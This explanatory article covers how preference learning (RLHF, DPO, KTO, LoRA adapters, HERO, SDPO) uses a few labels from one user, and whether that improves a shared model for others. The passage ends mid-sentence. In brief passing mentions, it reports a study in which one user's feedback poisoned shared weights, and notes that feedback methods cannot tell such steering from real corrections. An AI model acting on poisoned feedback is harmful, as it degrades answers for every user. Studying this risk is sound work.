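# Can one user's feedback improve a shared generative model? Learning from few preference labels

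## What is RLHF, and where can one user's feedback end up?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or rate the outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce ones like those they preferred. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an output good. The intuition, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

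RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. The introduction to Lambert's online RLHF Book now describes it as one part of "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The other parts are training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. RLHF mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

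The judgements normally come from many people. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for such data as a smaller one, typically delivered over six weeks. In one session, meaning a single sitting with the model, one person supplies from a few to a few hundred judgements. Whether so little feedback can improve a model, and for whom, depends on how the judgements are used in training and where they end up.

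### From one choice to a trained model

The standard RLHF recipe dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Developers start with a model that only continues text and train it on example questions paired with good answers, until it reliably answers what people ask. Learning from preferences begins after this training.

Suppose a user asks for a short apology to a customer whose parcel arrived late, and the model produces two candidates. Answer A is two plain sentences. Answer B is five sentences, with exclamation marks and a discount the user never mentioned. The user picks A. That choice is one preference label. It doesn't record the user's reason, which could be B's length, its tone or the discount. The label is also relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct or even good, only better than the other one.

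ChatGPT has collected labels this way, by showing some users two answers side by side. Image generators do something similar. Midjourney shows several pictures for each prompt, and Lambert writes that such companies fine-tune their models on the user's choice.

To learn from choices, developers need a link between a choice and a number. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every output a hidden score, its reward $r$, and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference between two scores:

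$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal rewards give 50%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change A's chance of winning, so the rewards have no absolute meaning.

Nobody observes these rewards, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common construction: a copy of the language model with one extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Training adjusts this network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the recorded choice. With the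 scores above, the user's choice of A gives a penalty of 0.31. A choice of B would have given a penalty of 1.31 and a much larger adjustment, moving the two scores towards each other. Over many thousands of labels from many prompts, the adjustments that reflect accident tend to cancel, and what people generally like remains. With a handful of labels they may not cancel, which is one source of overfitting.

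In the last step the reward model stands in for the person. The model under training, which researchers call the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer, writes answers to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The policy $\pi_\theta$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

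Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy from before the update. The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. It is zero when the policy and the reference model give identical probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only for outputs like those that people labelled, so its scores mean little if the policy's outputs become too different from them. Without the penalty, the policy can also end up repeating a single high-scoring answer.

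The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the apology had only two possible versions and the reference model wrote each half the time. If the reward for A is higher by 1, the trained policy writes A 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 88% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.99% with $\beta = 0.1$. The user's preference for A is equally mild in all three cases. The developer decides how strongly the policy favors A by choosing $\beta$, and this choice matters a great deal when there is little feedback.

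### DPO: the same goal without a reward model

Training two networks and sampling fresh answers all the while is expensive and often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, goes straight from the labels to the policy. It runs the result of the last paragraph backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy: it equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that extra term, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward at all:

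$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the loss for one label. Training makes its average over all the labels as small as possible.
- $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison (the plain apology) and $y_l$ the one that lost. Both answer the same prompt, which the formula leaves out to stay short.
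- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy under training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model.
- Each fraction measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one answer. A value of 1 means no change.
- $\beta$ plays the part it had in the KL penalty. A smaller value lets the policy move further from the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

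Before training, both fractions are 1, so the bracket inside $\sigma$ is zero and the loss for the label is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the plain apology and halves that of the gushing one, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls only to about 0.63, because the policy now implies a 53% chance that the user prefers A. Fitting even this one choice well requires much larger shifts in probability.

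Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. In tests on controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding a dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning against a reward model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the same formulas for the reward loss, the penalised objective and DPO.

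### KTO: learning from a single thumb

Most users only ever see one answer at a time, and perhaps click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. DPO cannot use such a click directly because it needs a pair of answers to compare. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) offers a method that can. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

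KTO starts from the same log-ratio as DPO, $r_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, for the one answer that the user rated. In place of a losing answer it puts a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the reference model. The loss for an example is

$$\lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))\right] \text{ for a thumbs-up,} \qquad \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))\right] \text{ for a thumbs-down,}$$

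where the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count. A liked answer must therefore become more probable by more than the general drift. If training raises its probability by some crude change that shifts everything, $z_0$ rises too and the loss hardly moves.

Despite the weaker signal, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO in models from one to thirty billion parameters. In one test they aligned Mistral-7B with only one rated answer per prompt, which left 72% less training data. GPT-4, as judge, preferred its outputs to the reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The margins of error overlap, so it is safest to conclude only that KTO did no worse. KTO also tolerated imbalanced data, which real clicks are likely to produce. A model trained without 90% of the positive examples still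 outperformed DPO. The method remains in use, for instance in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends it to programming.

All of these experiments used large public datasets, though, and none trained on one person's feedback. Two features of KTO seem less suited to that case. Estimating $z_0$ takes at least two examples, and the recommended batch size is 8 to 128, so three clicks in a session would not fill a batch. KTO also nearly ignores examples that are very hard for the current policy to fit. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this protects against mislabelled data, but in a pool of many users' clicks, the click that contradicts the rest may come from someone with different taste.

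### Four places where feedback can go

Both DPO and KTO change weights. Much of what a user tells a model never gets that far.

| Where the feedback goes | What changes | How long it lasts | Whose outputs change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation's context | The text that the model reads before it answers | Until the conversation ends | This user's, in this conversation |
| A stored memory | Notes that the system adds to later conversations | Until someone deletes or revises them | This user's |
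| Per-user parameters | A small add-on to the frozen model | Until the provider replaces it | This user's |
| The shared weights | The model itself | Until further training overrides it | Everyone's |

Feedback takes effect fastest through the context. If the user writes "shorter, and no exclamation marks", the next apology comes out shorter because the model computes every reply from the whole conversation. The model's weights don't change, so the exclamation marks may well return in a new chat without memory.

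A stored memory carries the request into that fresh chat through the context. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones", much as custom instructions are. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, mostly saved what users told it to remember. Since April 2025 a background process has also written notes from past chats, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a more capable version of it in June 2026. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) reports on 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of them without the user asking, and most (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had said. Because these memories are written notes about the user, a taste that nobody has put into words is hard to store in them.

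Per-user parameters can hold such a taste, since training can shape them from labels alone. The common tool is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced to avoid retraining whole models. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, which are big tables of numbers. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. In GPT-3, the largest model adapted in the paper, a matrix can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, so the add-on for that matrix needs only about 98,000 numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original until training begins.

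Adapters are small enough to make storing one per person conceivable. For GPT-3, the stored file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions take about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. A server can keep the large model loaded and swap adapters in and out, although serving many different adapters in the same batch is awkward if the provider has merged them into the weights for speed. Hu and colleagues built adapters for tasks and did not test them on individual people. Methods for learning one user's taste this way came later.

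One user's feedback changes the model for other users only if it is used to update the shared weights. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out. If someone gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even if that person has opted out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when someone rates a response from its chatbot Claude, the company keeps the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity before using it, and may train on it. Once that link is gone, the feedback can no longer be used to tune anything for the person who gave it. Neither company promises to train on any given rating, and Lambert notes that some applications use such preferences only to compare models.

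*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed experimentally that feedback from a single ordinary user, once trained into shared weights with either KTO or DPO, can change the answers everyone gets. The paper studied attacks, so the change was for the worse.

Feedback that takes one route can also end up in another. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and remembered information for training when a personal account has "Improve the model for everyone" turned on.

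To the user, all of this can look the same. The model got the apology wrong, the user complained, and the model got it right. A user could easily conclude that the model has learned something permanently, but it is unclear how many do. In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), users had oversimplified or mistaken ideas of what happens to their input, with some treating it as a signal of quality and others as training data. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched chat logs from a service that had no memory between sessions. Of 450 conversations that appeared to rest on a misconception, only 8 assumed that the assistant could recall an earlier one. That share is small, but a false belief appears in chat logs only when a user types it out, and the study did not look for people who mistook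 a better second answer for training.

### Three meanings of "improve"

OpenAI's help page on training also conflates two separate claims. It says in one sentence that shared content makes models better at "your specific problems" and improves their general capabilities. The apology shows how one can be true without the other.

The feedback may make the model better *for this user on this task*. For example, the next apology for a late parcel might be short and plain, as the user wanted. Correcting the model within the conversation is often enough to achieve this, without changing any weights.

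One user's feedback may make the model better *for this user on new tasks*. For example, the same person might ask for a cover letter a week later. If the earlier choice reflected a general liking for plain prose, a memory or an adapter that recorded it will help. If the user only wanted to avoid promising a discount, the same record may make the letter too curt.

Or it may make the model better *for other users*. Another shopkeeper may want warmth and exclamation marks, and a third may be glad that the model has stopped inventing discounts. Updating the shared weights changes the model for both of them, whichever part of the choice the training picked up.

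Each claim needs its own test. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the new model's output to the old one's. Its meaning depends on who judges and on which prompts. For the first claim, the user compares new answers to the kind of request they gave feedback on. For the second, the same user compares answers to prompts that weren't used in the session. For the third, other people compare answers to their own requests. A model could win 80% of the comparisons in the first test and lose most of those in the third.

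## Can one person's feedback from a single session improve a model?

It can, at least for the person who gave the feedback and for the kind of request they judged. In several experiments, one real or simulated user supplied all the feedback, and after fifty to about a thousand judgements the model did much better by that user's standards. There is less evidence that the improvement carries over to that user's other requests.

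### A backflip and a bowling game

The early experiments trained simulated robots and game players. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the robot against it while the person kept comparing new clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. It had practised for about 70 hours of simulated time by then, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a much less elegant backflip.

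Christiano and colleagues gave the backflip feedback themselves, so it came from people who knew the algorithm. For most of their standard robot tasks, they hired contractors and compared their labels with simulated labels that always agreed with the task's true score. A human label was typically at least half as useful as a simulated one, and at most equally useful. The timing of the labels also mattered. When they all came at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The early labels covered only a beginner's play, and the reward model had captured only part of the goal.

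*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used even less of each person's time. Nine people each trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. After a short practice run, each person watched the agent for 15 minutes and sent roughly 1,000 signals of approval or disapproval. A neural network learned to predict the signals, and the agent always took the action with the highest predicted approval. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes.

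So little feedback was enough partly because the trainers' signals only had to adjust a small network on top of a part that was already trained. Warnell and colleagues had trained that part to compress the game screen, using frames without human labels, and they kept it fixed. Later methods for generative models save labels in much the same way, by starting from a large trained model and changing a small part of it.

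Both experiments produced agents for a single task, though. The robot only had to do backflips, so there were no other tasks that the feedback could improve or harm. A bowling score is also the same for everyone, whereas people disagree about what makes a good apology or a good picture.

### HERO: a few minutes of labels for an image generator

Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, starts each picture from random noise and removes the noise in a few dozen small steps, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

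Yang, Tao and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*. Applying DPO directly would take more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory, because training has to keep track of every step behind each picture. Their method, D3PO, treats each step as a separate decision. When a person prefers one picture, training counts every step that led to it as better than the matching step for the other picture. This worked without a reward model, but to get fewer deformed hands, Yang and colleagues sorted 1,000 pictures in each of five rounds, which is a lot to ask of one user in one session.

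Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, set out to reduce that burden. Their method repeats five steps:

1. **Labelling.** The generator makes a batch of 64 or 128 pictures for one prompt. The person marks each picture "good" or "bad" and picks one "best" picture from the good ones.
2. **Embedding.** A small network learns to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that good pictures end up near the best one and bad pictures far from it. For a best, a good and a bad picture, the loss is $\max\{d(\text{best},\text{good}) - d(\text{best},\text{bad}) + 0.5,\ 0\}$, where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. The loss reaches zero once the good picture is closer than the bad one by a margin of 0.5.
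3. **Reward.** Each picture's reward is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the best picture. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction, and lower the more they diverge.
4. **Update.** A reinforcement-learning method called DDPO makes the steps that led to high-reward pictures more probable. It changes only a LoRA adapter.
5. **Saved noise.** The next batch doesn't start from fresh noise. Half of it starts close to the noise that produced the best picture, and the rest starts close to the noise behind the good ones.

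The embedding turns a coarse judgement into a graded one. If two pictures are both marked "good", the one that more closely resembles the favorite gets the higher reward. To test whether this helps, Hiranaka and colleagues also trained a version that gave good pictures a reward of 1 and bad ones 0. On a prompt for a narcissus flower, the success rate was 40% before training, 78% with that version and 91% with the full method.

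In each round, DDPO limits how far the model can move from the previous round's model. D3PO likewise uses the model from each round as the reference model for the next. So unlike a KL penalty with a fixed reference model, neither method keeps the model close to the original.

Judging took about half a second per picture, plus a few seconds to choose the best one. Giving 512 labels over eight rounds therefore took a person about five minutes. Three people each trained their own model this way for each of four prompts: "photo of one blue rose in a vase", a black cat sitting inside a cardboard box, a narcissus by a spring with its reflection, and mountains viewed from a train window. The table gives the share of pictures that met the conditions for success.

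| Method | Feedback used | Blue rose | Black cat | Narcissus | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0.354 | 0.422 | 0.406 | 0.412 |
| Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | None | 0.479 | 0.365 | 0.276 | 0.938 |
| DreamBooth (training on example pictures) | Four favorites from the first batch | 0.479 | 0.453 | 0.854 | 0.922 |
| DDPO with a general reward model | 584,000 preference pairs, not about these tasks | 0.710 | 0.555 | 0.615 | 0.375 |
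| HERO | 512 labels from one person | 0.807 | 0.750 | 0.912 | 0.995 |

HERO did best on every prompt. The general reward model had learned from more than a thousand times as many judgements, yet training against it made the mountain pictures slightly worse than no training at all. Hiranaka and colleagues suspect this is because people usually prefer a landscape without a window in the way. A few hundred labels on an unusual request can therefore help more than a huge collection of labels on pictures in general.

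Hands were harder to improve. HERO raised the share of normal hands from 11.9% to 34.2% with 1,152 labels, while D3PO had reached 33.3% with about 5,000. The D3PO figure comes from the earlier paper, in which different people judged which hands were normal, so the reduction in labels is approximate. About two in three hands were still deformed after HERO's training. HERO can only make good pictures more frequent if the model already produces some, so the first batch must contain at least one.

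### How much of that gain came from the labels?

Some of the improvement was possible with much less effort. On the mountain prompt, GPT-4's rewording alone raised the success rate from 0.412 to 0.938, even though GPT-4 had no information about what the evaluators wanted. Rewording made the cat, narcissus and hand results worse, but for a view from a train, it is probably worth trying a better prompt before retraining a model.

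DreamBooth compares better with HERO than the table suggests. It used only the four pictures that each person liked best in the first batch, yet it achieved most of HERO's gain on the narcissus and mountain prompts. It also raised the rate of normal hands to 28%. When Hiranaka and colleagues tried different wordings for DreamBooth's prompts on the narcissus task, most combinations succeeded more than 90% of the time. HERO's hundreds of extra labels clearly helped with the blue rose and the black cat, where DreamBooth barely improved on the original model or on a reworded prompt.

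The three people who gave the labels also scored the results, each judging the models trained on their own labels and the alternatives. Each user is the right judge of whether a model improved for them, but they may have been generous to a model they had just spent time training, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which method made each picture. The conditions for success also left limited room for taste. For example, a hand needed exactly five fingers, and no part of the cat could pass through the box. The scores therefore mainly show that one person can teach a model to meet a fairly objective standard.

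A larger complication is that HERO's success rates come from pictures that started near noise the person had already approved, while someone who types the same prompt into an ordinary generator gets fresh noise. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a list of promising starting points stored outside the weights. Hiranaka and colleagues also trained on the cat prompt with fresh noise throughout, and concluded that saving the approved noise makes learning more efficient. A provider could keep such a list for one user without changing the shared model.

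The saved noise also makes the tests on new prompts harder to interpret. Two people had each trained a model on the mountain prompt, one favoring green scenery and the other snow. Hiranaka and colleagues then asked both models for a "hiker watching beautiful mountains from the top of a hill", and the pictures still reflected each person's preference. This is an example of feedback helping the same user with a new request, but the new request closely resembles the old one, and the evidence consists of sample pictures.

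In the content safety test, training on the single prompt "sexy", with labels that discouraged nudity, raised the share of safe pictures on 14 other suggestive prompts from 57.5% to 87.0%. The feedback clearly affected more than the prompt it was given on. However, both tests used the new weights and the saved noise together to generate the pictures, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

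### Learning from the user's next message

Rating a response "bad" doesn't explain what was wrong with it. Chatbot users often explain in their next message, by asking for something shorter or pointing out an error. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train directly on these follow-ups, a form of implicit feedback, without ratings, a reward model or a second answer to compare.

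The method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), exploits the fact that a model can usually act on a complaint once it is in the context. After the user has replied, the same model processes the original request again, this time with the reply added as "a future user message" that should guide the answer. It doesn't write a new answer. It only computes how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) of its old answer would have been with the reply in view. Comparing this with the original probability gives every token an advantage:

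$$A_i = \log \frac{p_i^{\text{with}}}{p_i^{\text{without}}}$$

- $p_i^{\text{with}}$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th token of its old answer with the follow-up in view.
- $p_i^{\text{without}}$ is the probability that it gives to the same token without the follow-up. Both probabilities take into account the conversation up to the request and the earlier tokens of the answer.
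- $A_i$ is positive if the follow-up makes the token more probable and negative if it makes the token less probable.

In the example of the apology for the late parcel, the user might reply "no exclamation marks, please". Perhaps the model originally gave the exclamation mark after the first sentence a probability of 20%, and gives it 2% with the reply in its context. The advantage is $\log(0.02/0.20)$, about −2.3, so training sharply lowers the probability of that exclamation mark. The word "sorry" might go from 50% to 55%, an advantage of only about 0.1, so training barely changes its probability. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would have penalized both.

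On average, these token-by-token adjustments move the model's ordinary predictions towards the ones it makes with the follow-up in its context, which puts the correction into the weights. The name includes "self-distillation" because the same model acts as the teacher when it has the follow-up and as the student when it doesn't.

In some of the 24 example conversations that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined, the user's follow-up changed the subject instead of correcting the response, for instance by asking for 27 times 4 after receiving a draft email. The advantages in those cases were close to zero, so an update would have changed the model little.

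### How quickly one simulated user changed a model

To test personalization, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to write summaries for a single user who wanted them concise, casual and suitable for beginners. The larger Qwen3-8B simulated the user and generated the follow-ups. On 256 prompts not used in training, the trained model won more than 85% of comparisons with the original after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. Each batch contained 16 interactions, so the first 50 allowed only about three weight updates.

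This is the fastest improvement in any of these experiments, but the set-up made it easier. The simulated user commented briefly on every answer and only on the preferences in its profile, while real users leave, change the subject or complain about something else. Qwen3-8B also acted as the judge, with the same profile in its instructions. It was told to judge only style and ignore factual correctness, so a breezy summary that got the facts wrong could still win. The result shows that a few dozen clear comments can shift a small model's style, but not that one person made it better at summarizing.

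Kleine Buening and colleagues also compared SDPO with the much simpler method of putting the user's profile into the original model's prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. SDPO matched this baseline and sometimes beat it. So for a preference that fits in one sentence, a line in the user's stored instructions would achieve nearly the same thing, with no training and no risk to other users.

In another test, the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model quickly unlearned the old style and adopted the new one. This is useful when a user changes their mind, but it also means that if two people with opposite tastes trained the same weights, the second person's feedback could undo the effect of the first person's.

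A model can learn compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed this by teaching Qwen3-8B three preferences in sequence, with 500 interactions for each, on a broad mix of real-world prompts. The profiles for such tests include a user who dislikes emojis, one who dislikes filler praise such as "Good question", and one who wants short answers with little formatting. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the users and served as the judge because Qwen models were too unreliable in these roles. The prompts were so varied that this is better evidence than the summaries that feedback can help the same user with new tasks. However, the researchers had chosen compatible preferences, which made them easy to combine.

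A different experiment needed more than one session. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated people from different professions using the personal agent OpenClaw for their work. A separate judge model scores each of the agent's actions as good, bad or neutral based on the user's next message, so the system can learn even from "thanks, looks good", which contains approval but no instruction. If the message contains a real correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint, which the system uses the way SDPO uses the raw follow-up. The model aligned with each simulated user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions, more efficiently than methods that build up memories or skills.

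That advantage over memory is consistent with the written profile's strong showing in the SDPO test, because the profile was complete and correct from the start, whereas a memory system has to infer the user's preferences from conversations and may get them wrong.

All of these language experiments used simulated users. In the robot experiments, contractors' labels were typically somewhat less useful than simulated ones, and real chatbot users would probably need more interactions too. They might also steer the model toward unsafe behavior. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO cannot by itself distinguish an attempt to do this from a helpful correction.

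### General gains took thousands of conversations

The same method can learn from many people at once. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations between users and older ChatGPT models. The first run used a set that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision, and the second used a random sample. Each set contained about 50,000 interactions.

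| Benchmark | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Filtered conversations raised every score by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Random conversations produced smaller gains and made mathematics and coding slightly worse. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval from the filtered set but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, improved only modestly.

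The gains came from the information in users' reactions, not from copying the old answers. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the ChatGPT responses in the filtered set, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

A single simulated user needed 50 interactions to change the model's style, while these benchmark gains of a few points took a thousand times as many. The two results measure different things. The model can already produce a style on request, so training only has to make it the default. The benchmarks cover many kinds of request, and any one user's comments are irrelevant to most of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not report these benchmarks for the models trained on one simulated user, so we don't know whether those models got better or worse at anything the user had not commented on.

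## Does what one user teaches help other users?

One user's feedback can help other users if it identifies something they would also want fixed. If the feedback reflects a personal taste, training the shared weights on it may make the model worse for other people. Collecting more labels from the same person shows more precisely what that person wants, but doesn't show whether anyone else wants it.

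### Shared and personal preferences

A user's reward for an output has two parts:

$$r_u = r + d_u$$

Here $r$ is the average reward across everyone the model serves, and $d_u$ is how far user $u$ departs from that average. Suppose people on average rate a plain apology 0.5 higher than a gushing one, and the user who picked the plain version rates it 1.2 higher. Then 0.5 of this user's preference is shared and 0.7 is personal. After hundreds of comparisons from this user, the estimate will settle at 1.2, but the developer needs labels from other people to learn how much of that is personal.

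Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, build reward models along these lines, with one set of numbers for everyone and an offset for each user. They expect people to share preferences about factuality and safety but differ over style. Ordinary reward models and DPO don't separate shared preferences from individual ones. Li and colleagues show that when several people label the same pair, an ideally fitted model reproduces the proportions of their choices, so if 70% chose A, it gives A a 70% chance of being preferred. When one user supplies all the labels, that user's choices alone determine these probabilities.

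### Facts and tastes

Some feedback has a $d_u$ close to zero. If a user rejects a program because it crashes, or a picture because a hand has six fingers, almost anyone else would too. One person's report can therefore help everybody, and the developer can often check it, for instance by running the program. HERO's labels for hands were mostly of this kind, so other people would probably also have preferred the hands it produced after training.

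How much people disagree depends on the request. For *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) collected eight answers from strong language models to each of about 10,000 open-ended prompts. They then simulated 1,000 users, each a different weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. A majority of these users had the same favorite answer on only about half of the test prompts. Their choices varied more on prompts with words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where". The figure of one half doesn't carry over to ordinary chatbot use, because the users weren't real and Zollo and colleagues looked for answers of similar quality that people might disagree about. The difference between the two kinds of prompt is more believable, since we would expect it of real people too.

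People don't entirely share preferences about safety, though a developer might assume they do. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements between human annotators from each of two datasets. Some were about formatting or personal taste, but annotators also often disagreed about refusals, including refusals on safety grounds.

A single label can also mix complaints that other users would share with ones they might not, as when the user rejected the gushing apology with its exclamation marks and invented discount. A follow-up such as "we aren't offering a discount" is much more useful for other users than the label alone, because it identifies the shared complaint.

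### What are 100 labels from one person worth?

A simplified calculation shows how much the personal part matters. Treat each label as a noisy score for one question, such as how much better a plain apology is than a gushing one. (Real labels are usually choices, which makes the mathematics messier but doesn't remove the problem.) Users' true preferences vary around $r$ with variance $\tau^2$, the between-user variance. Each user's labels scatter around that user's own preference with variance $\sigma^2$. If $U$ randomly chosen users give $m$ labels each, the average of all the labels estimates $r$ with variance

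$$\frac{\tau^2}{U} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Um}$$

An extra label always shrinks the second term, but it shrinks the first only if it comes from a new user. The table uses $\tau^2 = 0.25$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, so the noise variance of a single label is four times the variance in taste.

| Users | Labels from each | Variance of the estimate | Equivalent number of independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
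| 1 | 10 | 0.35 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.26 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.251 | just under 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.035 | 36 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0125 | 100 |

The last column is the effective sample size, which is 1.25 (the variance of one label from one new person) divided by the variance of the estimate. The developer learns about as much about the average user from one user's 100 labels as from 4.8 labels from different people. Another 900 labels from the same user would add almost nothing.

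Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people in one village, whose answers tend to be alike. They measure the similarity with the intraclass correlation, $\rho = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.2 here. They then divide the number of answers by the "design effect", $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers from each village. For 100 labels from one user, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.2 = 20.8$, and $100/20.8$ is again 4.8.

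The result depends heavily on $\tau^2$. When a user reports a crash, $\tau^2$ is close to zero, so 100 labels are worth nearly 100. If tastes vary as much between users as labels vary within one user, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the same 100 labels are worth about two.

Even a poor estimate of $r$ might be better than none. Suppose the current model treats plain and gushing apologies as equally good, and the developer replaces that zero with the average of one user's labels. For a randomly chosen other user, this reduces the expected squared error only if

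$$r^2 > \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

With 100 labels and the variances above, the average preference must be larger than about 0.51 in either direction, which means the common preference must be stronger than the typical difference between people. If $r$ is 0.5 and tastes follow a bell curve, about one user in six prefers the gushing version. If the session comes from one of those users, the update will move the model the wrong way for most people, and a longer session will make that mistake more certain.

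Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a more general result about reward models. It limits the gap between a model's average loss on the training labels, $L_{\text{train}}$, and its average loss across the whole population of users, $L_{\text{pop}}$. In the notation used here, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

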